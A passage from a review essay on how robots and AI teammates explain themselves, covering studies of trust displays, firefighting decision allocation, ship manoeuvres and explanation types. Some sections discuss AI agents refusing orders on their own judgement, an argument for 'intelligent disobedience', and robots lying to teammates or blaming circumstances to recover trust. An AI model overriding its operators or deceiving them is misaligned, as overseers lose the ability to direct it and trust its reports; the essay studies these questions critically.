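Trust and performance were similarly mismatched in the first RoboLeader experiment, but its best group did well by rejecting bad advice, whereas the treasure hunters did well by following good advice more often. The number of treasures they found correlated strongly with how often they complied (*r* = 0.77). A justification such as "The new path leads to more treasure" gives a player nothing to check. Luebbers and colleagues warn that the same justifications would probably have hurt performance if the advice had been poor. They recommend policy-based justifications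 when the robot is more competent than the person or when time is short, and environment-based ones when the person's own judgement is better. These recommendations don't settle what to do in an anomaly, when time is short and the robot may also be wrong.

### A robot that says how far it trusts its partner

A robot can also judge how much to trust a person. Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, tested this at Delft with 120 people in a ten-minute simulated rescue. Their robot, RescueBot, estimated each person's competence and willingness in searching rooms, removing obstacles and rescuing victims. Each estimate started at zero and moved by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 depending on what the person did. For example, reporting a critically injured victim who was not there lowered both competence and willingness by 0.4.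 If its trust fell far enough, RescueBot stopped relying on the person and might recheck rooms they claimed to have searched.

In the baseline condition, the robot announced its actions and asked for help but never mentioned how much it trusted the person. In another condition, a live bar chart showed its trust in the person for each task, but not the reasons. In four more, people received explanations of the robot's trust through chat messages, text summaries or charts with explanatory text. One chat message explained that the robot now trusted the person less to search because they had reported a victim without first announcing the search.

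| Condition | Trust in the robot (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.66 | 3.79 |
| Chat messages with reasons | 4.12 | 4.41 |
| Live charts with reasons | 4.24 | 4.31 |
| Occasional text summaries with reasons | 4.09 | 4.51 |
| Occasional charts with reasons | 4.10 | 4.28 |

All four explained versions raised trust and satisfaction significantly above the baseline, while the bar chart alone did not. This is close to a comparison between an explanation and a bare status report, although the message is about the person rather than an anomaly. But neither trust nor satisfaction differed significantly between the chart and any explained version, so the result does not show that explanations were better than the chart alone. The chart may have had a smaller effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

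Other features of the study could have raised the ratings. Different students built each version, so the versions varied in many ways besides whether the robot gave reasons. The team recruited participants through personal networks, and people may rate a friend's project kindly. The robot's estimates were also consistently high, so most participants read about why it trusted them. A robot that explained why it distrusted someone might get a very different response.

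The behavioural results did not match the ratings. The chart alone raised RescueBot's estimate of people's competence from 0.66 to 0.80, as much as the chat messages did, while two of the versions with explanations produced no significant increase. People who can see their score may learn what earns points, such as announcing each search, so a higher estimate does not necessarily mean a better rescue. Most of the other behavioural measures, including how often people accepted the robot's suggestions, did not differ significantly.

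### Sharing beliefs about a teammate's goal

Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested whether people work better with an agent if they can see its guess about their goal. In their online game, the participant walks to one of four stations while a software agent, the fetcher, works out which one and brings the right tool. The analysis covered 279 people in three groups. One group always saw which stations the fetcher had not yet ruled out, another could click a button to see this, and the third never saw it.

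Seeing the beliefs made no measurable difference to the number of steps (*p* = 0.97), the time taken (*p* = 0.93) or workload (*p* = 0.24). With about 93 people per group, the experiment could have detected a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so these results are more informative than the null results from Minecraft.

The game may have left little for the display to improve. The fetcher starts by giving each station a probability of 25%. When the participant moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies its probability by 0.05 and rescales all four so that they add up to 100%. One step away from three of the stations raises the fourth to

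0.25 / (0.25 + 3 × 0.0125) ≈ 87%

A second such step raises it to about 99%, above the 95% at which the fetcher commits. A participant who walked clearly toward the goal would rarely have had a misunderstanding to correct.

The paper's subtitle says that sharing beliefs "boosts collaboration perception", but satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly either (*p* = 0.11). The claim rests on written answers, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one researcher checked. About 36% of people who could not see the beliefs described being confused by the fetcher, while 49% of those who always saw them described trying to influence it. This suggests the display changed how people thought about the game, but the researchers prompted ChatGPT to look for differences between the groups, and the paper reports no test of whether those it found could be due to chance.

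Amitai and colleagues also cite two experiments from 2023 in which agents that shared their intentions received higher trust ratings but did not improve performance. In the treasure hunt, by contrast, the best players reported the least trust. A study that measures only ratings can therefore show whether people would welcome a robot's explanations, but not whether the explanations would help them in a rescue. Likewise, people's preference for warnings before a failure does not show that the warnings would help.

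Simulators that already log every move can easily record participants' decisions alongside their ratings, but designing missions that show whether those decisions were sensible is harder. The Minecraft robot made no mistakes and the treasure-hunting drones usually gave good advice, so participants had little to gain from questioning either.

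## Firefighting and disobeyed orders: explaining a teammate's own decisions

The drones in the treasure hunt recommended a path and left the choice to the player. Other agents can act on their own judgement, determine which decisions a person gets to make, or refuse an order. Such an agent has to justify its own conduct when it explains itself, and a person who understands that conduct may have good reason to trust the agent less.

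### Dividing decisions between a person and an agent

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes an experiment in which 72 people supervised an agent that searched 14 offices for victims in simulated fires, built with help from the Rotterdam Fire Brigade. Each task lasted up to 15 minutes. Some decisions were moral, such as whether to send firefighters into a dangerous building to rescue a critically injured person. The agent either made these decisions itself or passed them to the participant, who could always overrule the allocation.

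To allocate a decision, the agent estimated its moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas that the researchers had fitted to ratings from 54 people. For sending in firefighters to rescue a victim, the formula was

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*L* − 0.48*D*

Here *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. *L* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit, *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire, and each is otherwise 0. If the temperature is above the limit and the victim is far from the source, *M* is 4.47 with 40 minutes left and 5.47 with 20 minutes left.

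Every participant worked with two agents. The less autonomous agent handed the participant decisions that scored above 3.5, and the more autonomous one handed over only those above 5.0. The researchers set these limits on either side of 4.2, the score at which people in the survey became uncomfortable with an agent deciding. With 40 minutes left, the less autonomous agent would leave the rescue decision to the participant, while the more autonomous agent would make it alone. With 20 minutes left, both would hand it over. The less autonomous agent gave participants 71% of the decisions, and the more autonomous one gave them 19%.

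Each participant saw one of three versions of the agents' messages. All three described the situation, the options, who would decide and the sensitivity score. The basic version included nothing else. The second showed how much each feature of the situation, such as the temperature, had raised or lowered the score. The third listed the possible good and bad consequences of each option. An invented example is "Sending firefighters in could save the victim but expose the crew to a collapse." None of the robot-failure experiments had tried listing consequences.

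### More disagreement, but no less trust

People who read about consequences overruled the agent's allocations significantly more often than people who read either of the other messages (*p* < 0.05 for both comparisons), mostly to take decisions back for themselves. In the questionnaire, however, the kind of message made no significant difference to how capable or ethical people rated the agents, or to how much they said they agreed with the allocations.

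The extra disagreement could be a failure of trust or better oversight, depending on which decisions people took back. With the more autonomous agent, people who read about consequences took back more decisions once the sensitivity score passed 4.1, while the rate stayed roughly flat with the other two messages. People who had simply lost confidence in the agent would presumably have taken back less sensitive decisions too. In interviews with 22 participants, five who had read about consequences and four who had seen the feature contributions mentioned human control and responsibility as a reason for taking over. Nobody with the basic message did.

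By the researchers' standard, people still intervened too little. When the more autonomous agent kept a decision that scored 4.2 or higher, participants took it back only 27% of the time. But that standard is based on how comfortable people are with an agent deciding, so it identifies the decisions people want to make themselves, which aren't necessarily the ones they make better than the agent would. A list of possible harms could also make almost any decision seem serious. Most participants rescued every victim, and the messages did not significantly change the share rescued, so it is unclear whether the extra interventions helped or hurt.

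Better oversight seems the more likely interpretation, but what people decided after taking over would be the most useful evidence. If they chose what the agent would have chosen, they accepted responsibility but lost some time. If they chose differently, an experienced firefighter could judge which choice was right. The effect was also small, at 0.086 on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote the consequences by hand, knowing what could happen in the game, whereas a robot in a real fire would have to predict them.

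The agent's autonomy did affect trust. Participants rated the less autonomous agent as more ethical (5.81 out of 7, compared with 5.44), but not as significantly more capable. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the two agents, and 22 of those 38 preferred the less autonomous one. Verhagen later designed TEAMS, a system for real firefighting robots that makes more modest decisions. It proposes and explains where to go next, then drives there by itself, which should help when smoke makes it hard to steer by camera.

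### An agent that explained its commands

*Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations with something close to bare status reports. In the online experiment, 44 people set up a small computer network in a training simulator. They connected the cables while an AI teammate configured the devices. A researcher secretly played the AI from a script.

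The AI asked half of the participants for permission before every action and only told the other half what it was about to do. Everyone completed two exercises. In one, the AI only said when it was starting and finishing a task. In the other, it also displayed the commands it was using and explained why it was using them.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Start and finish only | Commands explained | *p* |
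|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1.96 | 1.77 | 0.04 |
| Competence | 1.84 | 1.67 | 0.02 |

The AI that explained less received better ratings, which Hauptman and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that the constant messages may have overloaded people and made the AI seem less independent. A person moving cables also had little use for the reasons behind software commands. The explanations did not significantly improve people's sense that they understood the AI's actions (*p* = 0.19), and only 14% of participants asked for more explanation.

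However, all four averages are strangely low. On this scale, 1 means "strongly disagree", so participants generally disagreed that the AI was trustworthy or competent, even though a researcher was carrying out a beginner's task from a rehearsed script. If the data had been coded the other way round, with 1 meaning "strongly agree", the result would reverse. Trust would be 4.23 with explanations and 4.04 without, and competence would be 4.33 and 4.16. The article states the direction of the scale, so this is only a suspicion, but it is a reason not to base a design on differences of less than 0.2 points, especially since the article does not report whether explanations changed how well people worked.

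Hauptman and colleagues also tested whether the AI's autonomy changes the effect of explanations. They found no sign of this for trust (*p* = 0.45) or competence (*p* = 0.67). Verhagen and colleagues found no significant interaction between autonomy and the kind of explanation in how often people overruled the agent (*p* = 0.22). Neither result rules out an interaction, because interactions take large samples to detect and almost half of the firefighting participants did not notice that one agent was more autonomous. Still, the idea that more autonomous agents need to explain more has little experimental support. The stakes of the decision may matter more than the agent's general level of autonomy, since explaining consequences prompted the most intervention when moral sensitivity was high.

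### When people want the detail

Twelve of Hauptman and colleagues' participants then joined one of two online design sessions. They imagined a university IT support team with an AI teammate that would become less autonomous as the response to an incident progressed. Nearly all of them rejected the idea that explanations should simply increase or decrease with autonomy. They thought explanations should depend on how much the team needed to know at that moment.

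Participants wanted more detail when an action was risky or complex, when the task was new to them, or when the AI's confidence was low. For a routine job, one participant was content for the AI to go ahead if its confidence exceeded a set level, then report the outcome. Repetition annoyed participants, who expected a full explanation the first time something came up and much less after that. The AI would therefore have to track what each person already knew.

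Explanations that people can read later could resolve part of the conflict between wanting explanations and not wanting interruptions. The more an AI did on its own, the more participants wanted a written record of its reasons, so that they could work out later what had gone wrong. They suggested putting this record in the ticketing system where human colleagues already logged their work. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that an AI able to keep such a record could have more autonomy. But a record only helps with accountability and future incidents, and if the AI is about to shut down the wrong server, people need the explanation before it acts.

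The participants' trust in a confidence threshold is harder to justify. The drone in the swarm study was highly confident about mist that did not exist, and a threshold like theirs would have let it act without explanation.

### A robot that says no

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that AI teammates should be able to disobey an instruction when following it would be unsafe or counterproductive. The person who gave the instruction may not know about the danger, so a justified refusal can look like a malfunction or a lack of commitment to the team.

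In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game for about 20 minutes. Players could put out some fires alone but needed a robot's help with others. Halfway through, the robot refused to come because it was helping a bystander leave the building. Players could not see this. The robot became available again after 30 seconds. Half of the players read only "I'm busy." The others read that the robot could not come "right now" because it had to help someone get out of the building "first".

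Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine moments in the game.

| Moment | "I'm busy" | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last rating before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| Final rating | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did little to reduce the initial loss of trust. By the end, however, players who had read the reason had regained about 98% of the trust they had lost, compared with 51% for the others, and the final ratings differed significantly (*p* = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that the immediate emotional response to a refusal may be separate from the later judgement of it. The words "right now" and "first" in the longer message also implied that the robot would return. When it did, players had some evidence that the message was reliable.

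The results from the 20-item trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, are weaker evidence. Scores fell by 6.35 points when the robot gave no reason and by 5.79 when it gave one. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was significant (*p* = 0.047, compared with 0.090), but the two falls are almost the same size. A reason may help people recover their trust in the moment without much changing their overall opinion of the robot.

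The two refusals differed in more than the reason. "I'm busy" is curt, gives no hint of when help might come, and could suggest that the robot doesn't care. A fairer comparison would use a polite refusal of similar length in which the robot promised to return but gave no reason. Players also had to work with the robot, so the experiment could not show whether those who regained trust would have relied on it more.

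Trust might have recovered without an explanation if the game had lasted longer. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, an AI teammate's unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust, but by the third mission trust had returned to its level in the first. Participants' trust was not significantly related to how well they performed.

A separate paper with the same main title, Kuzmenko and Shvai's *When Robots Say No* (2025), compares robots that refuse orders with robots that obey them. Its 54 participants, mostly young adults in Ukraine, rated robots in ten written scenarios. In one, a supervisor told a robot to carry a crate that was too heavy for it. Robots that obeyed such risky orders scored 2.84 out of 7 for trust, compared with 6.11 for those that refused out of concern for people's safety and 6.20 for those that refused but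 offered a safer alternative.

Whether the robot obeyed or refused thus changed trust by more than three points, while the kind of refusal changed it by less than a tenth of a point. But the readers could see that every order was dangerous, unlike the players in the burning building. Every robot that refused also gave a reason, so the ratings don't show how much the reasons contributed. Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained software agents in a simulation where explained refusals helped to sustain trust, but their formula for simulated trust already included a bonus for explaining.

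### Explaining disobedience and explaining a lie

An explanation can also reduce trust. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, had 156 people respond online to written scenarios about a human or AI teammate. An AI's explanation of its action increased trust if it had disobeyed an order but reduced trust if it had lied.

The difference makes sense if people use the explanation to work out what kind of teammate they have. An unexplained refusal could come from a fault, a misunderstanding or a good reason, and a convincing explanation rules out the first two. But when the AI explains why it lied, it rules out the possibility that the falsehood was an honest mistake. That gives people reason to doubt what it says afterwards, including the explanation itself.

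This matches a warning in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning software, that people may judge a robot that chose to lie more harshly than one that made an unintentional mistake. The book also cites studies in which ordinary users seemed open to deception if it was guaranteed to benefit the team, but no agent can guarantee that in an emergency. Suppose a robot tells a firefighter that a room is empty to keep them off a weak floor. If the robot has overlooked a victim, the lie keeps out the only person who might have found the victim.

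Zhang and colleagues' participants only read about a lie, with no fire or deadline to deal with, so people who are actually lied to may react differently. Their reactions also varied with their gender and ethical outlook, so a single message may not affect a whole crew the same way. But if the result holds in practice, it would be dangerous to train or select agents for the trust ratings they receive, because an agent could score better by never admitting to a lie. Trusting an agent less after it admits to a lie is appropriate if it might lie again.

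### The act behind the message

The robot's longer refusal in the firefighting game was true, but the same words could have accompanied very different behaviour, as in these invented cases.

| What the robot is doing | What the player should conclude if they find out |
|---|---|
| Leading a bystander to the exit | The refusal was justified |
| Approaching a coat stand that it has mistaken for a person | Its priorities are sound, but its perception is unreliable |
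| Recharging its battery | Its messages cannot be trusted |

Since players could not see the bystander, their trust would probably have recovered in all three cases. In an experiment that compares only wordings, the message would appear to repair trust even when the robot did not deserve it. To test whether an explanation calibrates trust, researchers would have to vary what the robot does as well as what it says, and let participants discover some of the truth later.

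The reason a teammate gives for its decision matters because people use it to work out which act they are judging. Webb and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot did not follow a person's directions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. A designer who wanted only high trust would have the robot blame its circumstances every time, and its explanations would then be no evidence of why it disobeyed.

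Explanations are also less effective at repairing trust after a severe violation, according to a review cited by Webb and Hunt (2026) in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*. Webb and Hunt also describe an earlier experiment in which the researchers deliberately cut off communication with two robots during a simulated search. One unforgiving participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." The 14 US Air Force pilots interviewed for *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* said they might forgive unethical behaviour in a machine that was still developing, as a parent would, but not in one they considered mature. To trust a mature machine again, they would want to understand its processing, and they worried that they might not be able to.

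Webb and Hunt argue that a team should aim for enough trust for the task at hand, not as much as possible. A slow robot mapping an empty building needs little trust, so it can work alone. A decision with serious moral consequences may require more trust than any robot can earn. The team should then reduce the robot's autonomy and let a person decide, instead of trying to persuade people to trust it more. Their example is a robot that must choose between continuing its task and helping a civilian evacuate, which is similar to the choice the robot in the firefighting game made alone.

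Under that policy, the robot would have asked the player whether to help with the fire or lead the bystander out. The player would have to answer while fighting the fire, without having seen the bystander. To choose well, they would need to know what might happen to the bystander if the robot left. That kind of information led Verhagen and colleagues' participants to take decisions back.

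## Which kinds of explanation operators prefer

Listing the consequences of each option is only one way to explain a decision. Suppose an automated ship turns right to avoid a ferry crossing from its right, while an officer supervises from shore. The ship's software could give any of these five invented explanations for the turn.

| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | Message |
|---|---|---|
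| Causal | Why is the ship turning right? | Turning right because the ferry has right of way and we are on course to hit it. |
| Contrastive | Why turn right rather than slow down? | Turning right keeps us 600 metres from the ferry. Slowing down would keep us only 200 metres away. |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the decision? | If the ferry were due to pass more than 500 metres away, we would keep our course. |
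| Feature importance | What counted most? | Collision risk 70%, right of way 20%, staying on route 10%. |
| Projected outcome | What will happen next? | The ferry will pass 600 metres ahead in four minutes. We will arrive two minutes late. |

A contrastive explanation compares two actions in the same situation, while a counterfactual explanation changes the situation and describes the action that would follow. The kinds of explanation overlap, since the contrastive message here contains two forecasts. The 2021 paper *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* counts a statement of the agent's confidence as another kind.

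An officer can check the causal message by looking at the ferry, and the forecast by watching the distance over the next few minutes. The counterfactual message reveals the ship's safety limit, which helps the officer predict its next turn. The percentages are the hardest to use, because the officer can't tell from looking at the water whether collision risk should have had 70% of the weight or 50%.

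*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) tests explanation types in a dynamic simulator, measuring performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Most other studies compare only a few types and measure only some of these outcomes, so the evidence for each type comes from very different tasks.

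### Four officers and a ship that compares its options

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) added contrastive explanations to software that steers a vessel clear of others. The software simulates many combinations of speed and course, adds up seven costs for each, and proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The costs mainly cover collision risk, the international rules for preventing collisions, and changes from the planned or previous speed and course. The software then compares its proposal with the original route and with one alternative, such as a left turn, and reports the cost on which the proposal improves most. It expresses that cost in a sailor's terms, such as the closest distance between the two vessels.

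Suppose slowing down gets 40 penalty points for collision risk, 10 for breaking a rule and none for leaving the planned course, while turning right gets 10, 0 and 15. The totals are 50 and 25, so the software proposes the turn. The largest improvement is the 30 fewer points for collision risk, so the explanation gives the two passing distances. It omits the rule, where the improvement is smaller, and the detour, where the turn does worse. Explanations produced this way include only factors on which the proposal beats the alternative, so the officer has to work out the proposal's disadvantages from the courses and speeds listed on the screen.

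Four experienced deck officers watched videos of four simulated encounters and accepted or declined each of the software's proposals. They accepted all eight proposals when there was one other vessel, but four of eight when there were two. Three of the four refusals came in the same encounter, where the officers wanted to contact the other vessels and choose an alternative that broke a collision rule. The software could not negotiate, so its comparison left out what mattered most to them.

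The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to make decisions. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the planned path was already clear on the map. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

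Jose and colleagues conclude that the explanations are valuable in complex encounters but can add workload, especially in simple ones. With only four participants, the study is better grounds for a larger study than for conclusions about officers in general. Even if half of all officers disliked such explanations, about one in 16 samples of four would include only officers who liked them. Nobody supervised the system without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved any decision. The evidence on workload comes from comments and a question about reacting quickly, not from a workload scale. The officers could also pause and rewind the video. The researchers warn that novelty may account for some of the enthusiasm.

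Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative used in the comparison themselves. One said that comparisons with slowing down were unnecessary, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. That officer would therefore not have asked for the contrastive message in the invented example.

### What a contrastive explanation leaves out

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared full and contrastive explanations with no explanation. BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents choose their actions from a tree of goals and plans. In the paper's example, an agent can use a staff card to get free coffee from a kitchen, get better free coffee from a colleague, Ann, if she is in her office, or buy good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent takes its own staff card and goes to the kitchen.

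A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, had its own card, knew that a staff card was available, believed that Ann was out, preferred its own card to a colleague's, and preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer has only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use it. This contrastive explanation keeps only what helps explain the choice between the two actions. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive explanations typically stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten parts.

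But a contrastive answer may leave out the part that explains a mistake. If Ann has just returned, someone who has seen her can spot the agent's error in the full answer but not in the contrastive one. Likewise, if the invented ship's radar has misplaced the ferry, both passing distances are wrong, but the comparison between them still looks sensible.

In Winikoff's online study, 104 people read six scenarios, three about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group read them with full explanations, another with contrastive explanations, and a third with none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation side by side for all six scenarios and said which they preferred.

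People preferred the contrastive explanation in the first two scenarios and the full one in the third and fourth, and had no significant preference in the last two. Winikoff suggests that the third scenario used the wrong comparison. In the contrastive explanation, the robot said why it had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready. People may have wondered why it had flipped the pancake at all.

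Trust ratings were more consistent. On a five-point scale, the median ratings for the two systems were 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, and 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. This difference was significant for both systems (*p* = 0.009 for the pancake robot and 0.042 for the drone), although the drone result would not be significant after correcting for testing two systems. Without any explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from the ratings with either kind of explanation.

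The third and fourth scenarios show that preferences can mislead. People preferred the full explanations in both, but those who had received them were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who had received no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce confidence. Readers may also find more to disagree with in six reasons than in two. That would be useful if the system were wrong, but Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so the study could not test whether either kind of explanation helps people catch errors. It also measured opinions about written cases rather than performance.

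### Several reasons, briefly stated

Giving less detail about each reason can also shorten an explanation. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested this with 21 people who worked on software for autonomous underwater vehicles, including operators and engineers. These vehicles are often out of sight and send little data, so the system may be unable to determine at first why one has started to spiral upward. It might be surfacing to get a GPS position or moving to a safer depth.

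Participants watched three videos in which an operator used a chat window to ask about a vehicle's behaviour. One group saw several possible reasons in detail. For example, the vehicle was getting a GPS position "at the start of Survey0 to improve the quality of the data gathered". Another group saw only the most likely reason, in the same detail, and the third saw several reasons without the detail. Each reason came with a confidence level of high, medium or low.

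| Average rating | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand what the vehicles were doing (1 to 7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Worth reading (1 to 7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust (out of 100%) | 76.7 | 68.4 | 72.0 |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons were rated highest on everything except trust, where several detailed reasons rated highest. Only the two ratings of understanding differed significantly between groups, and this evidence is weaker than it appears. Each group had seven people. With one score per person, the paper's strongest test result would require almost no overlap between the groups' scores, but the scores overlap heavily. The analysis apparently treated each person's three sets of ratings as if they came from different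 people, which makes chance differences look more reliable. Participants also rated their own understanding rather than being tested on it.

The case for giving several reasons is still plausible. In the second video, the most likely reason changed as more data arrived. People who had been shown only one reason saw the explanation change, while the others had already seen the alternatives. An operator who knows that the cause could be either a clogged filter or a faulty sensor, as in the spacecraft example, is also less likely to act on the wrong one.

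How much detail an explanation needs may depend on what the reader already knows. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues contrast their result with a 2013 study of song recommendations by Kulesza and colleagues, in which the most complete and detailed explanations worked best. A specialist already knows why an underwater vehicle needs a GPS position, so explaining the reason adds little. But detail can help when it distinguishes between two plausible causes. Dutta and colleagues found that their more detailed diagnostic explanations improved performance most when uncertainty was high.

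Fixed wording seems to matter to professional users too. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues used templates because their intended users, such as the military and energy companies, preferred to avoid variable phrasing. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a later thesis from the same university (Heriot-Watt), compares templates with language models and examines causal, counterfactual and contrastive explanations. It reports that some styles improve situation awareness more than others.

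Showing operators every style at once, instead of choosing one, is risky. The five ship messages total 79 words, which take about 20 seconds to read. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explainability, reports that heatmaps helped people understand an AI system's reasoning in complex visual tasks. But it reports that explanations sometimes slowed people down, and that showing several types together could increase cognitive load.

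### Forecasts and probabilities

How useful a projected outcome is to someone in a hurry depends on what it forecasts. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) tested messages about hazards such as a pedestrian running toward the road. The shortest message was that the car had detected a running pedestrian. A longer one added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the longest also gave a "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian".

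Trust was significantly higher with the middle message than with either of the others. The researchers suggest that people could already foresee the danger once they knew the pedestrian meant to cross. The forecast may instead have alarmed them, because it gave the risk of a collision but not whether the car would brake. In the base-defence experiments, by contrast, forecasts described how the agent's own plan would turn out, and performance and trust rose.

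The middle message also created more workload than the shortest message or no message, especially when people could only read it. The longest message did not, which the researchers suspect was due to their experimental design, so the workload result is not a good reason to prefer longer messages.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared a wider range of explanations. Their 286 participants, none of them trained for the task, answered multiple-choice questions about short passages with advice from a virtual agent. Seven groups each received a different type of explanation, and an eighth received none. The types were:

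- a sentence about the most relevant feature of the passage
- a counterfactual, describing how the passage would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to be right
- a flow chart of three true-or-false checks
- a probability for each answer
- the percentage of experts who had chosen each answer
- three similar cases with their answers
- a relevance score for each feature.

People rated the counterfactuals, sentences and similar cases as more explainable than the probabilities (*p* < 0.01). This fits the vehicle-selection experiment, in which telling people how confident an aid was did not improve their accuracy.

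People who found the agent more explainable also trusted it more and performed better. But Silva and colleagues did not examine causation, and understanding a passage well may have led people both to answer correctly and to find the explanation clear. Explanations did not change how often people followed the agent's advice. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which gave them much better evidence about the agent than an operator usually gets during an emergency.

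### When the favourite is also the most effective

Several experiments covered earlier measured both opinions and performance, so they can show whether designers can safely choose the version people rated highest.

| Experiment | Highest rating | Best performance |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy, Wright and colleagues' first experiment | Reason with the age of the information | Reason alone |
| Treasure hunt, Luebbers and colleagues | Changes in the probability of finding treasure | Comparison of the two paths' expected results |
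| Missile game, Daronnat and colleagues | Missile paths | Priority numbers, by a small margin |
| Mine search, Tabrez and colleagues | Arrows and heatmap together | Arrows and heatmap together |
| Gearbox robot, LeMasurier and colleagues | Proactive explanation | Proactive explanation |

The highest-rated version was clearly the wrong choice in the convoy and the treasure hunt. In the missile game, choosing it would have done almost no harm, and in the mine-search and gearbox experiments it was also the most effective. But practice may explain the mine-search result, and the proactive message in the gearbox experiment contained the answer to the test.

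In the treasure hunt and the missile game, people gave the highest trust ratings to a display of the situation, such as a probability map or a missile's path. Mine searchers likewise trusted the heatmap more than the faster arrows. People may trust what they can inspect, even when a direct instruction or comparison would help them more. That preference is reasonable, because if the adviser had been less reliable, explanations people could inspect might also have led to better decisions.

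Most of these ratings measured trust rather than preference. An operator could trust an agent that gives detailed reasons and still prefer shorter messages during an emergency. In the gearbox study, the proactive explanation ranked first for both trust and preference.

### Novices and trained operators

Most of these preferences come from students and online volunteers, and trained operators may not share them. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang found that experienced participants and online novices perceived the drones' autonomy similarly and showed similar automation bias. This is weak evidence of similarity, because only seven participants were experienced.

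*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* reports a clearer difference between students and experienced controllers. Students thought AI affected their performance more than controllers thought it affected theirs, and less experienced people were more willing to use it. The type of explanation also affected willingness. The researchers think students may be less attached to traditional methods. But controllers may also know more about when an AI system could fail, which would make their reluctance reasonable. Age could also explain part of the difference, and willingness to use a system doesn't show that someone would use it well.

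Training seems to change what operators need from an explanation. The ship officers and underwater specialists could often understand a manoeuvre from the map or a few words, and needed less background than a novice would. But the officers wanted information that a novice might not think to request, such as a comparison of manoeuvres by passing distance and by the time until the vessels were closest. The study's screen also lacked the radar plots and camera view that navigators normally use. An interface designed around novices' preferences could therefore explain too much to experts and omit data they need.

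Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson, in *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, interviewed three astronauts and 12 other specialists to identify requirements for voice assistants on missions without real-time help from Earth. Tammer Barkouki worked on explainable AI for deep-space teams of people and robots at the University of California, Davis, but the laboratory's project page (Barkouki, 2021, in *HOME*) reports no results.

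*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* reports a survey on AI aboard crewed spacecraft. Most respondents had been astronauts or had lived in simulated missions, so their opinions are more relevant than those of online volunteers. But only 25 of the 123 people in the target group answered, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.
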